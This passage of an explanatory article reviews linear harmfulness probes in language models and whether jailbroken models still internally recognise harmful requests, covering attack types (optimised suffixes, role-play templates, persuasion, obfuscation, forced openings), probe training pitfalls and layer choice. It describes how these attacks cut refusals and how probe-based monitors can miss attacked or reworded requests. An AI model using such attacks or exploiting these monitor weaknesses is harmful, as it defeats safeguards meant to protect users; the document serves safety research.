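# Linear probes for harmfulness as a test of whether a language model recognises a jailbroken request

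## What a harmfulness probe is and what it is asked to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations without changing the network. A harmfulness probe is a linear probe that classifies whether a prompt asks a language model for something harmful. AI developers use such probes as low-compute monitors for misuse. Researchers also use them to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

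Jailbreaks raise the question of whether the model still recognises a harmful request. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) gave four chat models harmful requests, first plain and then inside four role-play wrappers, texts that surround the request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With the wrappers, the average refusal rate fell to between 0 and 10.4%, although the request was still plainly visible in the prompt. Part of the drop may be due to a change in the system message, a short standing instruction ahead of the user's text. Three of the models had one for the plain requests but not for the wrapped ones, while Gemma had none in either condition.

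Two explanations fit these numbers. The wrapper may stop the model from recognising that the request is harmful, or the model may still recognise the harm but not refuse. The difference matters in practice because a monitor could use the harm signal only if it survives the attack.

A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it recognised a request as harmful. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests the language model Minerva-7B on 124 pairs of risky requests and matched controls. The model complied with both requests in 59 pairs and refused both in 43. It refused the risky request and answered the control in only 22, so for about four pairs in five the answers do not show whether the model recognised the risk. A refusal does not prove that the model recognised the harm either. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters of requests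 with look-alike characters, inside a template that mentioned the encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests in this form, but also 99% of harmless requests on the same themes. In ordinary text, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones.

### From a prompt to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The model has a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the list. It computes that output partly from information in earlier tokens and partly from the token's own numbers. The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation here means its value at one layer for one token. Information flows only forward through the text, so an activation can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it.

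A chat model receives the user's message inside a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. Probing studies mostly read activations at one of two positions: the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, and the last prompt token, which ends the template immediately before the answer. The model has processed the whole request by either position, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations group mainly by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last prompt token.

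Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and Zhao and colleagues follow a common convention by counting as a refusal any answer that contains a phrase from a fixed list.

### The main kinds of jailbreak

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that a search algorithm adds to the end of a request and adjusts until the model complies. The standard algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs access to the model's internals. A role-play template inserts the request into a fixed text that casts the model as a character without scruples; *TERM* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, tests one called "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian". Persuasion attacks rephrase the request using techniques people use to persuade one another. Obfuscation hides the request in a cipher, an encoding or unusual characters, which the model must decode. With a forced opening, or prefill, the attacker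 writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

These attacks change different parts of the text. Suffixes and templates add material around the request without changing its wording, while persuasion and obfuscation change the wording itself. A forced opening adds words only after the last prompt token, so the prompt stays the same.

Jailbreak attacks also differ in their effects inside the model. *HARC* (2026), a paper on more robust safety training, describes three patterns in a model's activations over the prompt. DAN, a role-play attack, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals, and the activations for its prompts were close to those for harmless prompts. PAIR, in which one language model rewrites requests to get past another, pushed the harmfulness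 signal below zero while the refusal signal was active. Each explanation of the puzzle therefore fits at least one attack, so the question has to be answered separately for each attack.

### The probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a diagnostic for image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer and measured how well it predicted the image's category. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and stressed that a probe must never influence the model it measures. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the end.

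Language researchers used probes to study grammar and sentence structure, with a burst of work between 2016 and 2019, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Safety researchers have since trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, whether an answer is deceptive and whether a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. Probes are attractive largely because they add little computation, since the model already computes the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes for requests to help with cyberattacks, which informed the monitors the company now runs on its Gemini models. The paper also reports that probes are fragile when the inputs change. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and jailbreaks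 remained partly unsolved.

The formula is short. Let h be the activation and w a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(harmful) = sigmoid(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

*NeuroBreak* (2025), a paper on jailbreak mechanisms, uses this form and fits one probe per layer. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the probe *fires* when the probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

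One of the two usual ways to find w is logistic regression, which takes activations with known labels and adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, but the probe can easily overfit. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains on at most 450 prompts, and each activation has 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. With more numbers than prompts, some choice of w will fit almost any labelling of the training prompts, including a random one. A penalty on large weights helps reduce overfitting, but only the score on prompts outside the training set counts as evidence.

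The other way is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation of the harmful prompts minus that of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues obtain their harmfulness direction this way, using activations at the last instruction token. The method involves no search, but it ignores how widely each class scatters around its average. It also gives only a direction, so the researcher has to choose b separately.

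Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the activations average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference of means is w = (2, −1). Setting b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at (2, 1.5). A new prompt with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmful.

Now suppose that a wrapper moves this activation to (3.5, 3). The score is still 7 − 3 − 2.5 = 1.5, because the shift is at right angles to w. A smaller move, to (1.5, 1.5), gives a score of 3 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe no longer flags the request as harmful. As Tsatsos points out, a probe registers only the part of an activation that lies along w, so a modest change inside the model can flip the probe's result even though a much larger change in another direction can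 leave the score unchanged.

### Recall, false positives and AUC

Three figures describe how well a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that score above the probe's threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that do, so both depend on where the threshold is set. AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

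If a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, and two harmless ones 0.2 and −1.0, its recall at a threshold of zero is 2/3 and its false-positive rate is 1/2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If an attack lowered all five scores by 3, the AUC would stay at 0.83 but recall would drop to zero. A probe can therefore have a high AUC on attacked prompts without flagging any of them.

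AUC can also be used to score a model's behaviour. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, treated the refusals of Qwen2.5-1.5B as a harm detector. Under a forced opening, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%, and the detector's AUC was 0.51, barely above chance. A probe on the same model had separated plain harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.996.

### The protocol

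Researchers combine the probe with a record of the model's behaviour to test whether the model still recognises a request as harmful when a jailbreak has led it to answer. The full test has five steps.

1. Train a probe on plain requests, harmful and harmless, at a chosen layer and token.
2. Freeze it. The weights, the constant and the threshold stay fixed from here on.
3. Take harmful requests that were not in the training set, apply a jailbreak to them, and score both the plain and the attacked versions.
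4. Let the model answer, and record whether it refused or complied.
5. Cross-tabulate the probe's result with the model's behaviour.

The argument depends on training the probe only on plain requests before testing it on jailbroken ones. A probe trained on jailbreaks labelled "harmful" might learn only to detect the style of the attack, and would then fire regardless of the request inside. Plain requests don't contain that style, so the probe can't learn this shortcut from their labels.

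In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) carried out the first three steps on three chat models, using probes that compress the activation to 64 numbers before classifying it. The probes fired on about 95% of held-out harmful requests in plain form. When Doda placed the same requests inside jailbreak templates, the rate dropped to 86.9% for Mistral-7B, 72.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63.6% for OLMo3-7B. These rates combine requests the model would have obeyed with those it would have refused, so they don't show how often the probes fire on the ones it obeys. The probes also fired on 23% to 36% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the XSTest test set.

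Step four is difficult because an answer without a refusal phrase may be rambling or evasive. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore label refusals, harmful compliance and other answers separately. For their internal comparison, they also keep only requests that the model refuses in plain form, because a wrapper can't reverse a refusal that never happened. Automated judges also make errors. The one that Zhang and colleagues tried wrongly marked 61% to 70% of answers to harmless plain requests as successful jailbreaks. Kwon checked the content of the non-refusals and found coherent harmful material in 94% of them.

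Once the labels are sound, each attacked harmful prompt falls into one of four cells.

| | Model refuses | Model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe fires** | Harm decodable, attack failed | Harm decodable, attack succeeded |
| **Probe silent** | Refusal without a harm reading | Neither a harm reading nor a refusal |

"Decodable" means that a trained probe can read the property from the activations, whether or not the model makes any use of it.

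Prompts that the probe flags as harmful and the model refuses are the expected case, and they serve as a comparison group. If the probe scores obeyed prompts as high as these, a weaker harm signal cannot explain why the model obeyed.

When a model refuses a request that the probe does not flag as harmful, the probe may have missed harm that the model did recognise, or the model may have refused for some other reason. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with look-alike characters, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, which shows that a model can refuse for reasons other than recognising harm.

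When the probe fires and the model obeys, researchers describe the model as recognising the harm and complying anyway. The recognition rate is the share of obeyed harmful attacked prompts on which the probe fires. If a model obeys 80 of 100 attacked prompts and the probe fires on 60 of those 80, the rate is 75%. With Kwon's forced openings, nearly every prompt fell into this category. The probe's average score was 0.975 on the obeyed prompts, 0.966 on the same kind of request when it was asked plainly and refused, and 0.055 on harmless prompts. But Kwon's probe reads the activation at the last prompt token, which comes before the forced words, so the attack could not have changed that activation. The result shows that a strong harm signal was available to the model when it complied, but not that such a signal survives an attack on the prompt itself. When Kwon weakened the forced opening until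 the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and obeyed the other 29, the probe's score moderately predicted which ones it would refuse (AUC 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer).

Prompts that the model obeys and the probe does not flag may not support the other explanation, that the attack has hidden the harm from the model. The probe's result means only that the activation at one layer and one token fell on the harmless side of a fixed boundary. The harm may still be decodable at another token or along another direction. The boundary's position depends partly on the prompts used to train the probe.

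## Training data: what the probe learns to separate

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of prompts in its training data. Researchers want it to learn harmfulness, but the groups may also differ in topic, phrasing and whether the model refuses them. A probe that has learned one of these differences instead can flag harmless prompts and miss harmful ones. Its result on a jailbroken prompt is then poor evidence about whether the model recognised the harm.

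### Three labels that are easy to confuse

Researchers can label a prompt by whether the request is harmful, by whether the model refused it, or by whether an attack succeeded, meaning that the model gave the harmful help the attacker wanted. The labels agree on many prompts, but each trains a different probe. These cases show how they come apart:

| Prompt and answer | Request harmful? | Model refused? | Attack succeeded? |
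|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | Yes | Yes | No attack |
| Harmless request with alarming words, refused | No | Yes | No attack |
| Harmful request in a role-play wrapper, obeyed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful request in a role-play wrapper, answered with gibberish | Yes | No | No |

A harmfulness probe needs labels that describe the request itself, regardless of how any model responds. These labels usually come from the dataset. XSTest, for example, labels each prompt by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse it. Tsatsos trained probes on these labels without measuring whether the models refused any prompts.

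Refusal labels depend on the model. In Kwon's tests, SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 63% of plain harmful requests, so a probe trained on its refusals would have to group the other 37% with harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless instructions. Refusal labels would group the harmless prompts it refused with harmful requests.

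Refusal labels would also make the jailbreak test circular. A probe that predicts refusal should give a low score to any prompt the model complies with, so a low score on a jailbroken request would be no evidence that the model had failed to recognise the harm.

Even when the requests are labelled correctly, a probe may not separate harm from refusal. In Kwon's main test, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every plain harmful request but few of the ordinary harmless ones. On such data the labels for harm and refusal nearly coincide, so a probe trained on either could detect harm, refusal or a mixture. Training prompts on which the labels differ would help, such as harmful requests that the model obeys without any attack. Zhao and colleagues showed that the token position matters too.

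Only attacked prompts can be labelled for attack success. If all of those are harmful, harm cannot be what separates the successful attacks from the failed ones. Kwon's weakened forced opening provides such a contrast, because Qwen refused some of the harmful requests and obeyed the others. The refusal direction, which is the difference of means between the refused and the obeyed prompts, was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (the absolute cosine was 0.06, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel). Each direction alone predicted the model's choice weakly, with an AUC of about 0.65 for refusal and 0.64 for harm, while a full linear probe reached about 0.85. The model's choice could therefore be predicted from its activations, but mostly not along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 70 prompts.

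Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim rested on XSTest, where a direction based on harm labels and one based on refusal labels had a cosine of only about 0.1 in the deeper layers. But the two labels disagree on XSTest mostly because the model refuses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so the "refusal" direction had partly captured the wording.

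### The usual contrast: AdvBench against Alpaca

Many studies train probes on AdvBench and Alpaca. AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions that researchers use to test attacks. Alpaca is a large set of everyday instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", for training models to be helpful. Both are public and contain plain requests with no attack.

AdvBench and Alpaca differ in much more than harm. AdvBench entries mostly name a crime or an abuse openly and tell the model to produce something specific, such as a tutorial or a script. Alpaca entries cover cooking, grammar, trivia and other everyday topics, and few mention anything dangerous. A classifier could separate the sets by topic, vocabulary or the way the sentences begin, and the labels do not favour harmfulness over these other features.

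Kwon's probes, trained on this contrast, separated the two sets with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all four main models. They did less well on XSTest, which has different authors and phrasing. The probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but XSTest's harmful requests averaged only 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. XSTest's harmless prompts averaged 0.21, and 12% of them exceeded the threshold. The probe separated XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.79. It had learned something about harm that carried over to new prompts, but its high scores depended partly on AdvBench's style.

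Kwon compared the probe's average scores on AdvBench requests that contain words from a fixed list of alarming terms and on AdvBench requests that contain none. The averages were almost identical, at 0.983 and 0.982, so the probe was not just detecting the listed words. However, both groups share AdvBench's phrasing, so the comparison does not rule out that the probe detects the phrasing.

A probe can also score well on this kind of contrast when the network has learned nothing about harm. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed difference-of-means directions between Alpaca and BeaverTails, another collection of harmful prompts, at 39 snapshots from across the training of the language model Olmo 3 7B. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start, when the network's weights were still close to random. Even random weights give different words different activations,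 which is enough to separate two sets with different vocabularies.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. The AUC at early snapshots fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose unevenly during training and was high again in the final chat model. The post is informal and not peer reviewed, so it deserves limited weight. Still, the result suggests that a trained model's activations carry information about more than vocabulary, which a high AUC against Alpaca cannot show.

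### A worked example of a probe that learns style

Suppose that a harmless prompt without a harmful-sounding style has an activation of zero. Harm adds a vector u of length 1 to the activation, and the style adds 2v, where v also has length 1 and is at right angles to u. The style therefore changes the activation twice as much as harm does.

In the first training set, every harmful prompt has the style and no harmless prompt does. The harmful average is u + 2v and the harmless average is 0, so the difference of means is w = u + 2v. A harmful training prompt scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a harmless one scores 0. The threshold is halfway between them, at 2.5.

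In the second training set, half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless prompts have the style. The harmful average is now u + v and the harmless average is v. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels the style and leaves w = u, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Prompt | Activation | Style only on harmful prompts: w = u + 2v, threshold 2.5 | Style balanced: w = u, threshold 0.5 |
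|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the style | u + 2v | 5, fires | 1, fires |
| Harmless, without the style | 0 | 0, silent | 0, silent |
| Harmful, without the style | u | 1, silent (missed) | 1, fires |
| Harmless, with the style | 2v | 4, fires (false alarm) | 0, silent |

Testing the probe on held-out prompts from the first training set would not reveal the problem. Harm and style always occur together in that set, so the AUC would be 1. On a test set with only the two mismatched kinds of prompt, every harmless prompt would score higher than every harmful one, so the AUC would be 0.

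The balance does not have to be exact. If 75% of harmful prompts and 25% of harmless ones have the alarming style, then w = u + v and the threshold is 1.5. The plain-sounding harmful request scores 1 and the alarming harmless one scores 2, so the probe still gets both wrong. At 60% and 40%, w = u + 0.4v and the threshold is 0.9. The scores are then 1 and 0.8, so the probe gets both right. Logistic regression can handle more imbalance because it is fitted to classify individual prompts correctly, but it cannot separate harm from style unless the training data includes some mismatched prompts.

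The example also shows how a jailbreak could mislead a researcher. If an attack rewords a harmful request in a neutral tone, it removes 2v from the activation but leaves the harm component, u, unchanged. The first probe's score falls from 5 to 1, and the probe no longer flags the request. If an attack places alarming text around a harmless request, it adds 2v and the probe flags the request. Neither result would be evidence about whether the model recognises harm.

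### One probe for each category of harm

"Harmful" covers requests as different as tax fraud and bomb-making, so a single probe might learn some kinds of harm and miss others. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 categories, including employment scams, data theft, weapons and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from its category and ten Alpaca prompts as harmless examples. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. The main probes read the output of the attention component, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. A second set read the residual stream.

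Average accuracy on test data was 0.90 for the attention output and 0.89 for the residual stream, although each probe had only 20 prompts for training and testing combined. Shah and colleagues then tried the probes on new sources, using 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, and 100 school mathematics problems. They scored each prompt by the highest of the 55 probabilities. Accuracy fell to 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The residual-stream probes mostly classified the mathematics problems correctly but missed many of the HarmBench prompts.

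The 55 probes had nearly the same direction. In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the 55 probes' weights. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model represents different kinds of harm along roughly one line. But a difference in style between the data sources could also explain the similarity. All the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, so any such difference would appear in all 55 probes.

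Two of their other results fit this explanation. When they grouped the weight lists by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's own broader categories no better than chance. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, average accuracy was still about 0.87. Many different directions can separate so few prompts, and there is no particular reason to think the first one found in training is the model's representation of harm.

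The words that triggered the probes were also mixed. For the weapons probe at one layer, the highest-scoring words included "terrorism" and "security", but also "the" and "Halifax". Some probes gave high scores to plainly harmless sentences. A sentence about a chef sharpening knives and other "cooking weapons" scored 0.92, one about a severe "threat" of thunderstorms scored 0.85, and one about a club's "confidential" recipe scored 0.81.

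Maruyama and Pace, by contrast, used up to 1,000 prompts for each of seven harm categories and found related but distinct directions. The direction for privacy violations was furthest from the general harm direction, and the one for violence was among the closest. The two studies differ in model, dataset and method, and both used Alpaca as the harmless class, so they do not settle how many directions are needed to represent harm. For the jailbreak test, it is safer to check the probe on plain requests from each category that the attacks will use.

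### Separating wording from harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes detect harm or the wording that comes with it. They probed the last token at the last layer of seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their main classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Logistic regression gave similar results in the one model on which they compared the two.

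When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, accuracy exceeded 98% in every case. This test cannot show whether the probe learned harmfulness or some other difference between the datasets, because held-out prompts have the same authors and phrasing as the training prompts from their dataset. Earlier studies had concluded from similar results that models clearly separate harmful from harmless requests.

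Wang and colleagues next trained probes on the harmless Alpaca dataset and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They correctly classified between 79.2% and 95.2% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless dataset. Probes on larger models did no better. The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 0.5% of the HarmBench requests.

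A likely reason is that the probe learned to separate questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench, AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of instructions. A probe trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions can do well by treating instructions as harmless, but it would then miss most harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

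HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so the detection rates measure recall at one fixed threshold and do not show whether harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. Part of the failure may come from a badly placed threshold and part from a direction that has little to do with harm. Either problem would make the jailbreak test unreliable. The prompts were plain requests with no attack, and the probes still missed at least two-thirds of those in HarmBench. If such a probe failed to flag jailbroken HarmBench requests, it might have missed the same requests without the attack.

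#### What word counts can do

A *text-only baseline* is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, so it shows how much of a probe's accuracy is achievable without the model's activations. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts and combines the counts into a prediction. On the same data splits as the probes, its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and mostly exceeded 0.95.

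If simple word counts can solve the task almost perfectly, a probe's 98% accuracy on it is no evidence that the model represents harm. The probes may still rely on something other than word counts, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

#### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

To test the probes more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful requests, with Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless class, and tested them on the "cleaned" versions.

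The cleaned requests are all harmless, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. The same probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original datasets. In the worked example above, the cleaned requests correspond to harmless prompts with the style, which score 4, above the threshold of 2.5.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the cleaned requests, changing the sentence patterns but not the harmless meaning. The probes' accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Because the requests were harmless before and after paraphrasing, a change in harm cannot explain why the probes stopped classifying them as harmful. This is the paper's clearest evidence that phrasing alone can change a probe's output.

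The method has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to replace dangerous words with ones that look or sound similar, for example changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some cleaned requests may therefore read like misspelled harmful ones, which may explain some of the false alarms. The paper also reports only accuracy, so the probe may still have scored the originals higher than the cleaned versions. Finally, the harmful originals were not paraphrased. That comparison would be the closest to a jailbreak, because it would show whether a probe misses a harmful request that lacks the usual phrasing.

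Individual words also affected the probes' judgments. The probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words innocently. Kwon found only 12%, but the two studies used different models, layers and training data.

#### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly across Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They could therefore identify the harmful requests that probes trained on other datasets had missed. A probe can miss a harmful request because of poor training data, even when the model is able to recognise it. The comparison is imperfect because a direct question tells the model to consider safety, and the probes were applied to prompts without one.

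### Matched prompts

The worked example suggests training on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words. XSTest has this structure, with 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful counterparts of eight types. For example, the counterpart of "How can I kill a Python process?" is "How can I kill a person?". Because "kill" appears in both classes, the probe cannot use that word alone to tell them apart.

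Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each with one or two harmless types and their harmful counterparts. He trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until he had tested on every group. A probe could not succeed by memorising how a particular type of prompt looked, because its training data contained no prompts of the type being tested.

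For comparison, Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same groups. The classifier based on single words had an average AUC of 0.679, or 0.680 with pairs of neighbouring words added. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, close to guessing. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728. The probes reached between 0.878 and 0.931 and outperformed the best text-only classifier in all eight groups for all four models, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20.

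These results limit the scope of Wang and colleagues' conclusion. When both classes contain the same alarming words, a probe can still separate them well, even on types of prompt absent from its training data. The activations therefore contain information about harm that a linear probe can find, provided the training data does not give it an easier way to separate the classes.

The advantage shrank on prompts from another source. Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a set for measuring excessive refusal. He used 655 prompts labelled toxic in OR-Bench and 1,319 that sound harmful but were classified as safe by its moderation process.

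| Base model | Probe AUC on OR-Bench | Margin over text-only (0.640) | Margin on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The largest model kept its whole margin, while Llama's almost disappeared. Four models are too few to show a trend with model size, especially since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen kept more of its margin than the 14-billion one. Errors in OR-Bench's labels may also lower every score in the comparison, because the labels come from automated or procedural moderation rather than an independent standard of harm.

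The same probes looked much better when Tsatsos replaced the alarming but harmless prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The AUC then rose to between 0.944 and 0.998, although the harmful prompts had not changed. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of the Alpaca prompts but 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench ones. An AUC for a harmfulness probe therefore means little without a description of the harmless prompts. (The threshold is a further problem, since one chosen on XSTest did not carry over to OR-Bench.)

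Beating a text-only baseline is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Tsatsos's text-only classifiers learned from at most 450 prompts and no other text. If "person" never appeared in the training groups, a classifier based on single words had no information about it. The probe reads the activations of a model trained on a vast amount of text, which already relates "person" to similar words. Some of the probe's margin may come from this general knowledge of language rather than from a specific representation of harm. A text classifier pretrained on a large body of text would be a stricter comparison.

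### Why adding more harmful prompts can make things worse

If a probe depends too much on AdvBench's phrasing, adding harmful prompts from other sources to its training data might help. Kwon tried this by training a new probe on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, and testing it on XSTest.

| Training data for the harmful class | Average score, XSTest harmful | Average score, XSTest harmless | Harmless prompts flagged | AUC |
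|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

On XSTest, the new probe's average score rose by 0.40 for both harmful and harmless prompts, and it fired more often on both. The AUC barely changed, so the higher scores on harmful prompts did not mean the probe was better at telling the two apart.

This could badly distort a jailbreak study. Suppose a researcher switched to the mixed probe and it fired on many more of the attacked prompts that the model had obeyed. The recognition rate would rise even though the model's activations had not changed. The researcher could tell that the increase came from the probe only by testing it on harmless prompts in the same form.

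Kwon does not establish why the mixture failed, but the worked example suggests a plausible explanation. Adding a second source gave the harmful class a wider range of phrasing without a matching range in the harmless class. The probe could then have learned to classify anything unlike an ordinary instruction as harmful, including XSTest's harmless prompts. If so, each new style of harmful prompt needs harmless examples in the same style.

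Writing matched prompts by hand is slow, which is partly why XSTest is small. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) selects prompts automatically, starting from 161,430 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a large collection that also contains harmless prompts in a similar adversarial style. In each round, a text-only classifier tries to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and the procedure keeps the half of the harmful prompts that the classifier separates least well. Removing near-duplicates and requests that language-model judges considered infeasible left 13,527 prompts. Word frequencies should be little help in telling these prompts from the harmless ones.

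Such a filter could supply training data for a probe, but it has drawbacks. A prompt that looks harmless to a text classifier may actually be harmless, so the filtered data may contain a higher share of mislabelled prompts. The study used the dataset's harm labels without checking each prompt. The filter also targets only word frequencies and could leave differences in sentence structure, which mattered a great deal in Wang and colleagues' tests. WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts are already attacks, so to train a probe on plain requests alone, a researcher would have to apply the same procedure to plain harmful and harmless prompts.

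## Choosing the layer

Even with well-matched training prompts, a researcher has to choose a layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so one set of labelled prompts can produce 32 different probes. Some will separate harmful from harmless requests better than others, and some will rely on features other than harmfulness.

### What changes with depth

Each layer adds to the activation without changing its number of dimensions, so the same training procedure works at every layer. Each layer still needs its own probe, because the model may represent the same property along different directions at different depths.

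Before the first layer, an activation depends only on its own token. The last prompt token is the same piece of the chat template in every prompt, so a probe on its activation there would do no better than chance. Attention then adds information from the rest of the prompt, and later layers combine it. For example, the model has to relate the verb to its object to tell "kill a Python process" from "kill a person". The last layers help predict the next token, so their activations also reflect what the model is about to write, which may be a refusal.

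Layers differ in whether a linear boundary can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though deeper layers cannot add information about the prompt that was not already in the text.

### Comparing probes across layers

A layer sweep trains one probe per layer and compares their scores. *NeuroBreak* did this on a Llama-3 model. It trained the probes on last-token activations from 3,600 prompts and validated them on another 400. Accuracy was lowest in the early layers, at 76%, exceeded 90% after layer 15 and peaked at 93% in layer 28. With 400 validation prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 93% is about 1.3 percentage points. The improvement over the early layers is therefore much too large to be chance, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

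It is less clear what these probes learned. The prompts came from a version of the SALAD-Bench test set with jailbreak attacks added, and the description of the training does not define the label "toxic". Elsewhere the system compares successful attacks with failed ones, so the probes may partly predict whether an attack will succeed. The sweep shows that the labels become easier to decode in deeper layers, but the same may not be true of harmfulness.

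Wang and colleagues compared the first, middle and last layers of three models. They trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, then tested them on held-out prompts from the same datasets and on AdvBench.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy, same datasets | AdvBench requests detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
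| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

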